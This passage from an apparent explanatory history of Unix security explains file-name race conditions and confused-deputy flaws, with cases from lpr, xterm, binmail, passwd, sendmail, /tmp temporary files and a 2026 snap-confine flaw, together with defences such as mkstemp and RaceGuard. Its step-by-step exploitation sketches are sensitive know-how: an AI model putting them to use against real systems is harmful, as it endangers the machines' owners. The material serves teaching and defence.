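The spooler could also disclose files. The oldest report is probably the one in VulDB's *Unix lpr symlink*, a catalogue entry for a flaw discovered on 5 July 1984 and published on 21 January 1985. The entry classifies the flaw as a disclosure of files through symbolic links but lists the technical details as unknown. A link to a file that Mike can't read would meet the first two parts of the test. The entry doesn't show how `lpr` opened the file, so we can't tell whether the flaw meets the third.

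Sense of Security's *BSD lpd Access Control Bypass* (2017) describes a better-documented version. Mike first stalls the printer by sending it a long job or unplugging it. He asks `lpr` to print one of his own files through a link, and after `lpr` accepts the job, he replaces the file with a link to one he can't read. When the printer is available again, `lpd` opens the target as root and prints it. Sense of Security, a security company, called this a race condition, but Mike can take as long as he likes while the printer is unplugged. The attack meets all three parts of the test, since `lpd` uses authority Mike lacks to open a file he chose, and the request contains nothing about him.

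The Berkeley developers kept root's privileges and added another check. `lpr` recorded the document's device and i-node numbers on a line in the control file. A comment in BSD's *printjob.c* labels this line "symbolic link protection". Before printing, `lpd` compared these numbers with those of the file the name now led to.

In 2017, Jacob Zimmermann of Sense of Security reported a flaw in the comparison. `lpd` stored the i-node number in a 32-bit variable, but some file systems use 64-bit numbers. Mike could find or create a file whose i-node number had the same last 32 bits as a protected file's, and then swap the two files. The flaw affected OpenBSD up to version 6.1 and FreeBSD up to 11.1.

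Some disclosure flaws did depend on timing. *race condition allows a user to read any file* (tymm, October 1999) reported that `lpr` on Red Hat Linux left a gap between checking a file and copying it. tymm tested the attack with a deeply nested directory, which presumably slowed path resolution. Red Hat's *File access problems in lpr/lpd* (1999) announced a repair, and eight days later Red Hat released new packages to fix problems the repair had caused.

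### Spoolers that leave the reading to the user

In an October post to a Unix discussion group, *hazards of linking directories*, jbn (1984) argued for a safer design. The spooler would open the document while running as the requester, then start a second program to make the copy under the service account that owns the spool directory. He called this "a little more complex but much safer".

Patrick Powell and Justin Mason took a similar approach in LPRng, a complete rewrite of the Berkeley spooler. Its `lpr` could run as an ordinary program, which opened the document with the user's own permissions and sent the content to `lpd` over a network connection. The link option no longer served a purpose, and they dropped the option to remove files because several users had accidentally deleted documents they wanted to print. Administrators could still install `lpr` setuid root to work with some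 older spoolers, which accepted connections only from ports reserved for root, but it gave up root's identity once it had connected.

Powell (1995), in *LPR/LPD bugs*, wrote on Bugtraq on 25 July that LPRng "does not have ANY of these problems". The design supports his claim for `lpr`, which has no authority beyond its caller's and so fails the first part of the test for a confused deputy. `lpd` had to start as root to use its network port, but Powell and Mason wrote it to use root's power only for that purpose.

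Five years later, Powell (2000), in *LPRng lpd should not be SETUID root*, admitted that it had been a mistake to install `lpd` setuid root by default in versions 3.6.1 to 3.6.15. Users who started `lpd` themselves could make it append log messages to existing files owned by the account it ran under. He told administrators to remove the setuid bit.

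## How does a file change between the check and the use?

Programmers of setuid programs had a standard way to respect the user's own permissions. Before opening a file that the user had named, the program called `access`, as `lpr` did. Bishop and Dilger use this fragment, slightly shortened here, as the typical example:

```c
if (access(filename, W_OK) == 0) {
    fd = open(filename, O_WRONLY);
    /* now write to the file */
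}
```

The first line checks Mike's permission, but `open` runs with root's privileges and would succeed on any file. The code therefore protects other people's files only if both lines act on the same file. Both use the same name, but the kernel looks it up separately for each call, and Mike may be able to change which file it refers to between the two calls.

This flaw is a time-of-check-to-time-of-use race, or TOCTOU race (Bishop and Dilger write TOCTTOU). The time between the two calls is the attack window.

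### xterm's log file

xterm is a program that shows a command-line session in a window, and it could also append the whole session to a log file. Many systems installed it setuid root. A patch that Suarez posted in 1995 shows what it needed root for: opening terminal devices and updating the system's record of who was logged in. Neither had anything to do with the log.

According to DOVES (1998), a database of security flaws at the University of California at Davis, xterm called `access` on the log file and then `open`. The log was usually in the user's home directory, where Mike can replace any file. Suppose that he starts logging to `/home/mike/log`:

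| Time | What xterm does | What Mike does | What `/home/mike/log` refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | Creates an ordinary file | Mike's file |
| 2 | Calls `access`. The kernel checks Mike's permission, and the answer is yes | | Mike's file |
| 3 | | Deletes the file and puts a link to `/etc/passwd` in its place | The password file |
| 4 | Calls `open`. The kernel checks root's permission | | The password file |
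| 5 | Writes the session to the open file | Makes the lines he wants appear in the window | The password file |

If Mike makes the switch too early, the `access` check fails because he may not write to the password file, and xterm does not open it. If he is too late, xterm writes to his own file. He loses nothing in either case and can try again.

The flaw meets all three parts of the test for a confused deputy. The program checked Mike's authority, but in a separate call, and the `open` request still contained nothing about him.

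In November 1993, the CERT Coordination Center warned that anyone with an account could use the xterm flaw in X11R5 and earlier versions of the X Window System to become root. The flaw was exploitable only if xterm had the setuid or setgid bit set. *Race Conditions, Files, and Security Flaws* (Bishop, 1995) makes the general point that a race does harm only in combination with privilege.

The official patch turned logging off by default, and CERT warned that a variation of the flaw remained for anyone who turned it on again. Suarez (1995), in *safe logging xterm*, offered a Columbia University version that kept logging. It ran with the user's identity and switched back to root only for the few operations that needed it. The kernel then checked permissions itself, as in the repair Blaxell later wanted for the spooler, so no separate `access` call was needed.

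*CVE-1999-0965* (CERT CVE, 1997) has a severity score of 6.2 out of 10, which combines the maximum impact score of 10.0 with only 1.9 for how easy the flaw is to exploit. The low second score fits the common belief that races are hard to win, but attackers later found ways to lengthen the time between the check and the use.

### Checking after the open

Opening the file before calling `access` does not remove the race, as Bishop explained. Mike leaves the link to the password file in place while the program opens it, then replaces the link with a harmless file of his own before the program calls `access`. The programmer assumes that the process is now tied to one file, but `access` takes a name, so it checks Mike's file and succeeds while the descriptor still refers to the password file.

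Sun made this mistake when it repaired `/bin/mail`, which Bishop and Dilger call binmail. The program delivered messages by appending them to the recipient's mailbox, a file in a spool directory where, on many systems, anyone could create files. Before each delivery, binmail called `lstat` and continued only if the mailbox was a regular file and not a link. It then opened the mailbox by name and appended the message as root.

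If Mike replaces the mailbox with a link to `/etc/passwd` between these two steps, binmail appends the letter to the password file. With the right line in the letter, he can then log in as root without a password. If the link points to a file that doesn't exist, binmail creates it. As in the `/tmp/report` example, Mike controls what the name refers to, although he doesn't supply the name.

Sun's patch moved the `lstat` call to after the open. 8lgm (1994) reported in May that this defeated only its published attack script. Mike now needed the path to be a link during the open and a regular file during the check, and 8lgm considered him "virtually guaranteed to win". The patch also let users create empty files anywhere without a race, presumably because binmail created the file when it opened it, before the check.

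Alain Durand proposed checking the file both before and after opening it. Keith Bostic, one of the Berkeley developers, replied on Bugtraq that this made the race harder to win but not impossible, because an attacker could put the link in place after the first check and remove it before the second. Berkeley's own delivery program used a method that Bostic credited to Eric Allman. It called `lstat` on the name, opened the file, called `fstat` on the resulting descriptor, and compared the device and i-node numbers. `fstat` reports on the file the program has open, so a switch between `lstat` and the open causes a mismatch, and a later switch has no effect on the descriptor.

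Bostic and 8lgm agreed that the underlying fault was the writable spool directory. On SunOS it had the sticky bit, but Mike could still create a link where an account had no mailbox. Bishop mentioned the workaround of making sure every user always had a mailbox. Bostic thought this would be difficult because some mail programs delete a mailbox once it is empty. Berkeley's systems let only root write to the directory. Mail programs still worked there, but they could only empty a mailbox, not remove it.

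CERT's January 1995 advisory on `/bin/mail`, which replaced two from 1991, listed versions from Digital, Sun and Solbourne as vulnerable. CERT noted that the Santa Cruz Operation's version wasn't vulnerable to these attacks because it wasn't setuid root.

### One link, three switches

`passwd` becomes a confused deputy if Mike can choose which file it changes. The SunOS and HP-UX versions let him do this with an option (`-F` on SunOS), then used root's privileges to update the file he named.

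In the attack that Bishop and Dilger describe, Mike wants to log in as another user, say Anna. A file called `.rhosts` in her home directory lists people who may log in to her account from certain machines without a password. Mike can't write to her directory. He also can't simply give `passwd` the name of her `.rhosts`, because the program only changes the caller's own entry in an existing file. So he writes a password file of his own, named `.rhosts`, whose first line also works as an entry giving him access. He then creates a symbolic link, `link`, to the directory that contains it and tells `passwd` to use `link/.rhosts`.

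He switches the link between each row of this table and the next:

| What `passwd` does | Where `link` points | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Opens `link/.rhosts`, reads Mike's entry and closes the file | Mike's directory | It finds a valid entry |
| Creates the temporary file `link/ptmp` | Anna's home directory | The temporary file is in her directory |
| Opens `link/.rhosts` again and copies it into the temporary file | Mike's directory | Mike's text goes into the file in Anna's directory |
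| Renames `link/ptmp` to `link/.rhosts` | Anna's home directory | Anna's `.rhosts` now contains Mike's text |

In the third row, `link` points to Mike's directory, but the copy still ends up in Anna's, because `passwd` writes through the descriptor it got in the second row. In the last row, `passwd` uses names again, so Mike needs to switch the link back.

The program doesn't perform an explicit check like `access` here. It just assumes that a directory name means the same directory all four times.

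Mike had to make three switches in the right order, but only the second had to fit between two system calls that followed each other closely. In December 1994, a Bugtraq contributor who signed as "der Mouse" recorded the calls that SunOS `passwd` made. Between the first and second rows, the program waited for the user to type a new password twice, so Mike could take as long as he liked over the first switch. He could make the third while the program copied the file, which der Mouse remarked "may not be hard" with a large password file.

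Der Mouse also suggested a variant that would replace `/etc/passwd` itself by switching the link twice. The link points to `/etc` at first, to a forged password file only while `passwd` makes its copy, and to `/etc` again before the rename.

8lgm first advised removing the option from the program file. 8lgm (1994) corrected this advice within days because `yppasswd`, which changes passwords on a network, was a separate copy of the same program with the same flaw. According to the notes reproduced in Wright's *Sun Patch Id #102060-01* (1994), Sun's patch reserved the option for root unless an administrator had listed the exact path in `/etc/pwfiles`. The patch stopped Mike from choosing the file but left the four lookups unchanged. Listing a path in a directory that Mike could write to would presumably have brought the flaw back.

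### Two conditions for an attack

Bishop and Dilger call these cases binding flaws because the programmer wrongly assumes that a name stays bound to the same file. They identified two conditions that must both hold for an attacker to exploit one.

The programming condition holds when a program has an interval between two calls and the second relies on something the first established. In xterm, `access` checked that Mike could write to the log, and `open` relied on that result.

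The environmental condition is that an attacker can invalidate that assumption during the interval. Whether this is possible depends on the machine and its files, so the same program can be safe in one place and not in another. Ordinary use of `passwd` meets the programming condition, since it looks up names in `/etc` four times, but only root can change the entries there. With `-F` and a path that Mike chooses, the same code meets both conditions.

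Whether a pair of calls can meet the programming condition depends on how each refers to the file, since a descriptor stays with one file and a name may not. There are five combinations:

| First call | Second call | Can the name come to mean another file in between? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a name | Uses a name | Yes | `access`, then `open` |
| Uses a name and returns no descriptor | Uses a descriptor the program got separately | Yes | `stat`, then `fchmod` |
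| Uses a descriptor | Uses a name | Yes | `fstat`, then `chmod` |
| Uses a name and returns a descriptor | Uses that descriptor | No | `open`, then `fchmod` |
| Uses a descriptor | Uses the same descriptor | No | `fstat`, then `fchmod` |

(`chmod` and `fchmod` change a file's permission bits. `fstat` and `fchmod` take a descriptor instead of a name.)

`open` is on both the safe and unsafe sides of the table because it is safe as the first call of a pair, when later calls can use the descriptor, but unsafe as the second, when it has to look up the name again. The table doesn't cover changes to the file's contents, which anyone with write permission can still make while the descriptor is open.

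### How far can a path be trusted?

To decide whether the environmental condition holds, Bishop and Dilger divide the users of a machine into a trusted set, T, who will not change what a name refers to during the interval, and everyone else, U. Root has to be in T, as Bishop noted, since otherwise no file would be trustworthy. For an interval *I* and an object *o*, they define *w*(*I*, *o*) as true if somebody in U can alter the binding of *o* during *I*, and false otherwise. For a path that goes through the directories *d1* to *dn* to a file *f*, they prove that

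```
w(I, d1/d2/.../dn/f) = w(I, d1) or w(I, d2) or ... or w(I, dn) or w(I, f)
```

The proof is by induction on the length of the path. If Mike can redirect the first directory, everything after it leads somewhere else. If he can't, the same question applies to the rest of the path, which is one component shorter. A second result is that *w* for a symbolic link is the "or" of *w* for every component of the path the link contains.

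A single "true" makes the whole expression true, so a path is only as trustworthy as its least trustworthy component. Each directory along the way must pass these tests:

1. Its owner is trusted.
2. Not everyone can write to it.
3. If its group can write to it, every member of the group is trusted.

On SunOS, Solaris, IRIX and HP-UX, a directory that everyone can write to is acceptable if it has the sticky bit and the next component of the path already exists and has a trusted owner. The owner must be trusted because the sticky bit lets owners remove their own files. The file at the end of the path must also pass the tests if the program reads it. If the program overwrites the file, the file's own permissions don't matter, because the program doesn't depend on the old contents.

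In the following examples, a root process checks a path and then writes to it. T contains only root.

| Path | Components | Can Mike redirect it? |
|---|---|---|
| `/etc/passwd` | `/` and `etc` belong to root, and only root can write to them | No |
| `/home/mike/logs/run`, where root owns `logs` and `run` | `/` and `home` pass. `mike` belongs to Mike | Yes. He can rename `logs` and put a link in its place, even though he can't write inside it |
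| `/srv/report`, a link that root made to `/tmp/build/report` | `/` and `srv` pass. The link leads through `tmp`, which everyone can write to but which has the sticky bit, and then `build` | Not while `build` exists and only root controls it. If it disappears, Mike can create his own |

Checking only the last component would give the wrong answer for the second path, and checking only the path's text would miss the danger in the third. The test also has to cover every directory leading to a link's target.

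xterm's log, the SunOS mail spool and Mike's `link` all fail these tests. Bishop and Dilger published the test as a library function, so that a program could run it before using a file. Its answer holds for the whole interval only if the people in T are as careful as the definition requires. If root loosens the permissions on a directory halfway through, the proof no longer applies.

### Searching sendmail for races

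The two conditions suggest a way to look for these flaws before attackers do. A tool can scan a program's source code and list the intervals that might meet the programming condition, and a person can then judge whether each one could be exploited on the machines where the program will run.

Bishop and Dilger's prototype, which Dilger wrote in Perl, looked for pairs of calls within one function whose file name arguments were written identically. It didn't track the values of variables, so it missed a pair if the code stored `tempfile` in a second variable, `newfile`, and used that in the later call. It also ignored pairs in which one call used a file descriptor.

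They ran the prototype on version 8.6.10 of sendmail, a mail program with a long history of successful attacks against it. It reported 24 intervals. They checked these by hand and judged that 5 met the programming condition and the other 19 were false alarms. In many of the false alarms, the two calls could never run one after the other, or the same variable held a different file name in each call. In one, the supposed calls were text in a message that the program printed.

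Three of the five real intervals were combinations of `stat`, `access` and `fopen` on one configuration file. An attacker who could switch the file might make sendmail read from a terminal or take its settings from somewhere the administrator hadn't intended. The fourth interval, between checking the owner of the mail queue directory and changing into it, could reveal the names of some files in a directory closed to the attacker.

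The fifth was serious. Users could have their mail appended to a file, and sendmail wrote to that file as root. It first called `stat` to note the file's permission bits and later called `chmod`, by name, to restore them. If Mike replaced the file with a link between the two calls, sendmail gave the link's target the original file's permissions. This call didn't let him change the target's contents, but he could use it to make a private file readable to everyone.

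Bishop and Dilger give a hypothetical transcript of an attack on `/usr/spool/rootlog`, a log in which administrators received mail. Everyone could read the log and write to its directory. A user named Mike sends a letter to root and, during delivery, replaces the log with a link to the file of encrypted passwords. That file, previously readable only by root, becomes readable to everyone, so Mike can copy it and try to guess the passwords at leisure. Because the transcript is hypothetical, it doesn't show how often the race succeeds.

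They reported the flaw to sendmail's author. Version 8.7 replaced the call with `fchmod` on systems that had it, which puts the pair in a safe row of the table of calls. Bishop reported in September 1995 that version 8.6.12 had already corrected the problem, and the later paper does not explain the discrepancy.

The prototype found a previously unknown flaw in a program that many people had already examined, and Bishop called it "wildly successful". But this was one program, about four in five of the prototype's reports were wrong, and nobody knows how many races it missed. Tsafrir, Hertz and colleagues write in *Portably Solving File TOCTTOU Races with Hardness Amplification* that the later tools ITS4, Eau Claire and MOPS were more general and more accurate.

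Code checkers still look for the pattern. The documentation for Klocwork, a commercial checker, recommends calls that take a file descriptor instead of a file name. It also recommends shortening the time between check and use, which makes an attack harder but doesn't remove either condition.

### Why no tool can find every race

A better tool can reduce false alarms and missed flaws, but it can't be right about every program. Bishop and Dilger appeal to Rice's theorem, under which no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program has a given property of behaviour, unless all programs have it or none do. The theorem applies because some programs contain an exploitable race and others don't.

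If you add the `access` and `open` fragment, with a file in `/tmp`, to the end of any program that doesn't touch files, the combined program has an exploitable race only if the original program finishes. A tool that was always right about races could therefore tell whether any program finishes. This is the halting problem, which no procedure can solve.

Analysis can still be useful, because the theorem only rules out a tool that is precise for all programs. A tool can avoid all false alarms by reporting nothing, or catch every flaw by reporting every pair of calls. Bishop and Dilger call the first kind of tool deficient and the second excessive. Their own prototype missed some flaws and raised some false alarms, so they classed it as incomplete.

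Precision is also hard for more ordinary reasons:

- `stat` may be a check in one program and a way to print file details in another, so the tool has to know what the programmer wanted the result for.
- `/tmp/X` and `../tmp/X` may be the same file, depending on the directory in which the process is running.
- Links and permissions differ between machines, and the source code doesn't contain them.

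A tool that watches a program while it runs can see the actual paths and permissions. Bishop and Dilger proposed modifying the system calls to test whether the path is trustworthy at both ends of each interval. If the path is trustworthy at the first call, the test doesn't suffer from the same race, because nobody in U can alter the path and the people in T won't. If it is untrustworthy at either call, there is an exploitable flaw or a trusted user has made a mistake. This method can only examine what the program does in a particular run, and as they describe it, it warns about the race without preventing it.

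### An idea from the 1970s

Bishop dates the first identification of the flaw to 1974. A definition that McPhee published that year, quoted by Tsafrir and colleagues, doesn't mention files. It describes an interval between a validity check and the operation connected with it, during which somebody can deliberately change the checked variables.

Two years later, Abbott, Chin and colleagues (1976), in *Security Analysis and Enhancements of Computer Operating Systems*, described the same weakness and noted that it was "sometimes called" the time-of-check to time-of-use problem, so the name was already in use. They studied systems from IBM, UNIVAC and Bolt Beranek and Newman, and their main example is about memory:

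1. A user's program asks the operating system to read data into a buffer, and supplies the buffer's address. The system checks that the address belongs to the user and puts the request in a queue until the device is free.
2. While the request waits, the program changes the address to one inside the operating system.
3. The device becomes free, and the system reads the user's data over its own instructions.

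The queue gave the attacker time, as the printer's queue did with `lpr`. The address has the same role here as the path name did there. The system checks what the address refers to, leaves the address where the user can alter it, and then uses it again.

Bisbey and Hollingworth's *Protection Analysis* (1978) reported on a project to understand security flaws in operating systems and, where possible, find automatic ways to detect them. Both studies treated the flaw as one of a wider group of timing or synchronisation errors. Bishop and Dilger cite the two studies as the origin of their own work, which narrowed the problem to names and files.

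Tsafrir and colleagues credit Bishop with first showing systematically that Unix-like file systems are inherently prone to these races, because file names are meant to be changeable. The flaw remained common afterward. Tsafrir and colleagues cite Wei and Pu, who counted 20 CERT advisories about TOCTOU races from 2000 to 2004, 11 of which described races that let an attacker become root.

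## Why are temporary files in shared directories so easily hijacked?

Many programs need to store data briefly. A compiler saves its output for the next stage, a sorting program runs out of memory, or a shell script saves one command's results for another to read. On Unix, programs usually write these files to `/tmp`, because they can create files there no matter which user runs them. POSIX, the standard for Unix-like systems, requires the directory, as Michael Orlitzky pointed out in a 2026 mailing-list discussion.

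xterm's log was at risk because Mike controlled the directory it was in. In `/tmp`, he can interfere with any program whose file name he can guess. A program that always writes to `/tmp/report` relies on nobody else using that name, but Unix has no way to reserve a name without creating something there. Whoever creates the entry first decides what it is.

### Three ways to take over a name

The simplest attack is to plant a link at `/tmp/report` in advance, so that the program overwrites the link's target. Mike needs no timing, because the link can stay there for days until the program runs. (Linux can now refuse to follow such links, according to Ubuntu's *File handling*, so the attack needs a system without that protection.)

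A more careful program first checks that the name is free. *RaceGuard* (Cowan, Beattie et al., 2001) describes the usual sequence, in which the program calls `stat` or `lstat` to see whether the file exists, then calls `open` with the `O_CREAT` flag, which creates the file if it doesn't exist and otherwise opens it. If Mike creates his link between the two calls, the program overwrites the link's target. This is a TOCTOU race like xterm's, except that the program checks for a file's absence instead of Mike's permission.

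The link's target doesn't have to exist. Mike can point the link at `/etc/nologin`, a file whose presence stops ordinary users from logging in, and the program will create it. He may not need to win a race if the program checks with `stat`, which follows links and so reports that `/tmp/report` doesn't exist when the target is missing. `lstat` would detect the link.

Mike can also attack without links by creating `/tmp/report` as an ordinary file that everyone can write to. On a traditional Unix, a program that opens it with `O_CREAT` gets Mike's file, and the permission bits the program asked for have no effect because they apply only to new files. Mike still owns the file, so he can read whatever the program writes and change it before the program reads it back. *Avoid Race Conditions*, a chapter of a guide to secure programming, includes ordinary files among the variations on the link attack.

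An attacker gains the most from controlling a file's contents when the file contains commands. Wei and Pu (2005), in *TOCTTOU Vulnerabilities in UNIX-Style File Systems*, found that `rpm`, which installs software packages on Red Hat Linux, created a script file that it unintentionally let other users modify. An attacker could add a line to the script after `rpm` created it, and `rpm` would then run that line as root.

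### What the sticky bit protects

The sticky bit protects only entries that already exist, so it prevents none of the three attacks. It also protects Mike's entries, so if Anna's program tries to delete any existing entry with the name before creating its file, it can't remove Mike's link. A program running as root can delete the link, but Mike may put it back before the program creates its file. Wei and Pu therefore included deletion followed by creation in their list of call pairs that allow a race, although neither call is a check.

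### Any program can be the victim

A temporary-file attack doesn't require a setuid program, because Mike doesn't have to start the program or give it any arguments. If root uses `cron`, the daemon that runs commands at set times, to run a nightly script that writes to `/tmp/report`, Mike can use root's authority through that script.

Ordinary users are at risk too. If Anna's program follows Mike's link, it can overwrite any file that Anna can write to. The program runs with authority that Mike lacks and lets him choose the file it acts on, so it is a confused deputy even though neither Anna nor Mike has special privileges. Cowan and colleagues demonstrated this with `rcsdiff`, a program for comparing versions of a file. When an ordinary user ran it, it overwrote a file in his home directory.

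The flaw is hard to contain because any program or script that writes to `/tmp` can be vulnerable. By contrast, an administrator can list all the setuid programs on a machine and remove the setuid bit from some of them.

### From `mktemp` to exclusive creation

The C library function `mktemp` chooses names for temporary files. A program passes it a template such as `/tmp/reportXXXXXX`, and it replaces the six X's to form an unused name. It returns only the name, so the program has to create the file in a separate step. Using `mktemp` in the obvious way therefore creates the same race. `tmpnam` and `tempnam` also return only names and have the same problem.

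The Linux manual page *mktemp(3)* now begins its description with "Never use this function". Some versions of the function followed 4.3BSD and built the name from the process ID and a single letter, so a process could get at most 26 different names.

The safer function, `mkstemp`, takes the same template but creates the file and returns an open descriptor. It calls `open` with the flags `O_CREAT` and `O_EXCL`, a combination known as exclusive creation. According to Debian's copy of the manual page for `open`, the call then fails if the name already exists, even if it is a symbolic link, wherever the link points. The kernel checks the name and creates the file in one operation, so Mike can't claim the name between the check and the creation.

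If the call succeeds, the program can rely on three things:

1. Nothing existed under that name at that moment, not even a link to a missing file.
2. The process itself created the file, so nobody else owns it or had it open beforehand.
3. The descriptor refers to the new file, and continues to do so whatever happens to the name.

Exclusive creation has limits:

- It applies only to the last component of the path. If Mike owns `/tmp/build`, he can still redirect `/tmp/build/report`.
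- It doesn't guarantee that the program gets its file. If Mike has already taken a fixed name, the call fails, so he can block the program but can't misdirect it. `mkstemp` tries another name.
- It doesn't choose sensible permissions. According to the Linux manual page *mkstemp(3)*, versions of the GNU C library up to 2.06 created the file with read and write permission for everyone. A copy of the page at LinuxReviews gives the later behaviour, read and write for the owner only.
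- It doesn't guarantee that the name will still refer to the same file later.

Kennaway (2000), a FreeBSD developer, advised programmers on Bugtraq to create temporary files with `mkstemp` or put them in a private directory. Creating a directory fails if the name is already taken, and if only the owner can write to the directory, an attacker can't plant anything inside.

Programs were slow to adopt the safe methods. The Linux manual traces both `mktemp` and `mkstemp` back to 4.3BSD, and POSIX didn't drop `mktemp` until 2008. According to Cowan and colleagues, programmers who wanted their code to run everywhere kept using `mktemp` because the safe methods weren't available on every system. The Apache web server was still using it in 2001.

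### How hard is it to guess the name?

Some programs added their process ID to the file name, as in `/tmp/report.1234`, so that two copies of the program wouldn't use the same file. This does little against Mike, because Linux traditionally numbered processes in order, up to 32,768. Mike can start a process, look at its ID and expect the next few programs to get slightly higher numbers. If he doesn't know when the program will run, he can plant a link for every possible ID.

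The table shows the chance that 32,768 guesses include the right name:

| How the program builds the name | Possible names | Chance that one is right |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed name | 1 | Certain, with a single guess |
| Process ID | 32,768 | Certain |
| Process ID and one letter | 26 × 32,768 = 851,968 | 1 in 26, if Mike can't predict the letter |
| Six random characters, each one of 62 letters and digits | 62⁶, about 56.8 billion | About 1 in 1.7 million |

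Suppose a script runs once a night and picks a new random name each time. With 32,768 links in place, Mike would have a 50% chance of succeeding after about 1.2 million nights, or 3,300 years. If the script used its process ID instead, he would succeed on the first night. `mktemp` skips names that already exist, so he would also have to create the link after that check.

These odds assume that the characters are really random. Luca Berra wrote on Bugtraq in 1999 that version 2.1 of the GNU C library no longer combined the process ID with a letter to form the name. But according to Zalewski (2002), in *[RAZOR] Problems with mkstemp()*, most implementations of `mkstemp` still derived the name from the process ID and the time, so an attacker could guess it.

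A random name also stops being secret once the file exists, because everyone can list the contents of `/tmp`. The hacker group L0pht (1999) released a tool that watched a directory and copied short-lived files as they appeared. Exclusive creation doesn't depend on secrecy, because if Mike guesses a name and creates a file there first, `mkstemp` picks another name.

### RaceGuard

Since many programs continued to use `mktemp`, Cowan and colleagues tried to protect them without changing their code. They worked at WireX, a company that sold a hardened version of Linux, and added RaceGuard to its kernel. It works as follows:

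1. When a process checks for a file and the kernel finds none, RaceGuard stores the name in a short list for that process.
2. If the process later tries to create a file under a stored name and something is already there, RaceGuard treats this as an attack and kills the process before it opens the file.
3. If the process creates the file without a conflict, RaceGuard removes the name from the list, so that the program can use it again.

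The second step would miss a link to a missing file, because the kernel finds no existing file. RaceGuard therefore resolves each stored name twice, once following links and once not, and stops the process if the results differ.

The list holds only seven names because the designers expected programs to create a file soon after checking for it. Child processes inherit the list because in shell scripts one process often makes the check and another creates the file.

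To test RaceGuard, Cowan and colleagues needed attacks that worked every time, so they altered `mktemp` to pause for 30 seconds and print the name it had chosen. They then attacked RCS, `rdist`, `sdiff` and shadow-utils. Without RaceGuard, all four programs overwrote a file they shouldn't have touched, but with it the attacks failed. The test shows that RaceGuard can recognise the attack, but it doesn't measure how often attackers win such races in practice.

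RaceGuard added little overhead overall. Checking for a file that didn't exist took 8.8 microseconds instead of 4.3, but building the Linux kernel several times took only 0.4% longer, and a web server had no measurable slowdown. RaceGuard ran on up to half a dozen developers' workstations for about six weeks. At first it raised false alarms with the Mozilla browser, which reused names, and with CVS, which looked for the same name in different directories. RaceGuard's developers changed the design to fix both.

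RaceGuard is designed to miss some attacks rather than kill harmless programs. A script that searches many directories for a command can push the important name off RaceGuard's list of stored names. RaceGuard also ignores attacks like the one on xterm, in which the file already exists when the program checks for it. And if a program opens `/tmp/report` without checking first, RaceGuard has no stored name to compare, so a link planted in advance still works.

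### How common is the flaw?

No one has a complete count of these flaws. When Linux kernel developer Kees Cook proposed a kernel protection, he cited "hundreds of examples" over the years, called the list likely incomplete, and linked to a search for "/tmp" in the CVE catalogue of known flaws Cook (2012), in *[PATCH 1/2] fs*. That search is only a rough guide because it can include unrelated entries and misses flaws whose descriptions don't mention the directory.

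Cowan and colleagues searched the SecurityFocus database in a similar way. A search for "race" returned 75 results, 24 of which did not contain "tmp" or "temp". About two thirds of the reported races therefore mentioned temporary files, and a random sample suggested that many of the remaining 24 involved them too.

For each of 22 programs with known races, Wei and Pu identified the pair of system calls responsible. Twelve of the programs, including Samba, OpenOffice and the printing system CUPS, called `stat` and then created the file with `open`.

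They also tested about 130 common utilities on Red Hat 9 by recording each one's system calls as it ran, and found five potential flaws. That is about 4%, which is closer to a rate than the other figures but probably too low for the utilities as a whole, because the test could detect a flaw only if the program happened to run the faulty code.

Some kernel developers objected to Cook's proposal, arguing that programs should just use `mkstemp` or exclusive creation. He agreed that they should, but replied that people keep writing new software with the same mistakes.

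### When root deletes the file

Exclusive creation stops Mike from taking a temporary file's name beforehand, and the sticky bit stops him from removing the file afterwards. Michal Zalewski showed in December 2002 that a third program can undo this protection. Many systems ran a cleaner such as `tmpwatch`, which deleted old files from `/tmp` once a day. It ran as root, so the sticky bit didn't restrict it.

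`tmpwatch` called `lstat` to find out a file's age and then deleted the file by name. Mike could put an old file under a name that a program was about to use, then remove it after `tmpwatch` had checked it. If the program created its own file under that name before the deletion, `tmpwatch` would delete that file instead, and Mike could create a replacement. This took precise timing, but he could make many attempts in a single run.

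With a slower method that needed hardly any precision, Mike could suspend a setuid program he had started, wait for the cleaner to remove its temporary file as too old, and then let the program continue.

Zalewski concluded that programs should trust only the descriptor from `mkstemp`, not the file's name. Shell scripts have trouble following this advice because the `mktemp` command creates the file safely but gives the script only its name. He considered almost all scripts that used it "fundamentally flawed", which is too strong for machines that don't automatically delete old temporary files, because the sticky bit continues to protect the file there. But Red Hat Linux ran `tmpwatch` every day to delete such files, and its `logrotate` program, which archives old logs, wrote commands to a file in `/tmp`, closed it and then had a shell run it by name as root.

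### A directory that came back with a new owner

The same problem gave ordinary users root access on Ubuntu in 2026. *snap-confine + systemd-tmpfiles = root (CVE-2026-3888)*, which the security company Qualys published on 17 March, concerns `snap-confine`, a privileged program that builds a sandbox (a restricted environment) for applications in Ubuntu's snap format. The program kept a working directory inside the application's own `/tmp`. Root owned the directory, so the sticky bit prevented other users from removing it.

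But `systemd-tmpfiles`, which cleans `/tmp` as root, deleted the directory after 30 days without use on Ubuntu 24.04, or 10 days on later versions. A user could then create their own directory with the same name. The next time `snap-confine` built the sandbox, it trusted the new directory as if it were the original. By changing the contents at the right moment, the user could replace system libraries inside the sandbox and eventually become root on the whole machine.

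The attacker didn't need a symbolic link because they owned the directory itself. Qualys described the flaw as an interaction between "two otherwise secure programs". The cleaner correctly identified the directory as old, and `snap-confine` had created it safely, but neither program accounted for the other's assumptions.

Qualys' *CVE-2026-3888* (2026) scores the flaw 7.8 out of 10 for severity and rates the attack as complex because of the wait. According to Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-3888* (2026), the flaw requires automatic cleaning of the directory, which was on by default in Ubuntu 24.04 and later. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, released corrected packages.

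Zalewski replied that the report gave him "flashbacks from 2002" and that he found it hard to believe distributions still had a `/tmp` that everyone could write to. Orlitzky answered that POSIX requires the directory but forbids using it as `snap-confine` did. He added that systemd's developers had published a page on how to avoid this problem.

Qualys had found a related flaw before the release of Ubuntu 25.10, which was to include basic commands rewritten in Rust. A daily root script deleted old directories from `/var/crash`, which everyone can write to. The new `rm` looked up the full path again for each directory it entered, so a user could replace a directory with a symlink and make root delete files elsewhere on the system. Rust prevents many memory errors, but it doesn't stop a program from looking up the same name twice. Ubuntu switched back to the older GNU `rm` before the release.

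## Can a program check again and again until the race is too hard to win?

If a program has to look up the same name twice, it can try to make the race too hard to win by repeating the checks. Mike would then have to win fifteen races in a row instead of one. Dean and Hu (2004) proposed this in *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit* for `access` and `open`, the pair of calls behind the xterm flaw.

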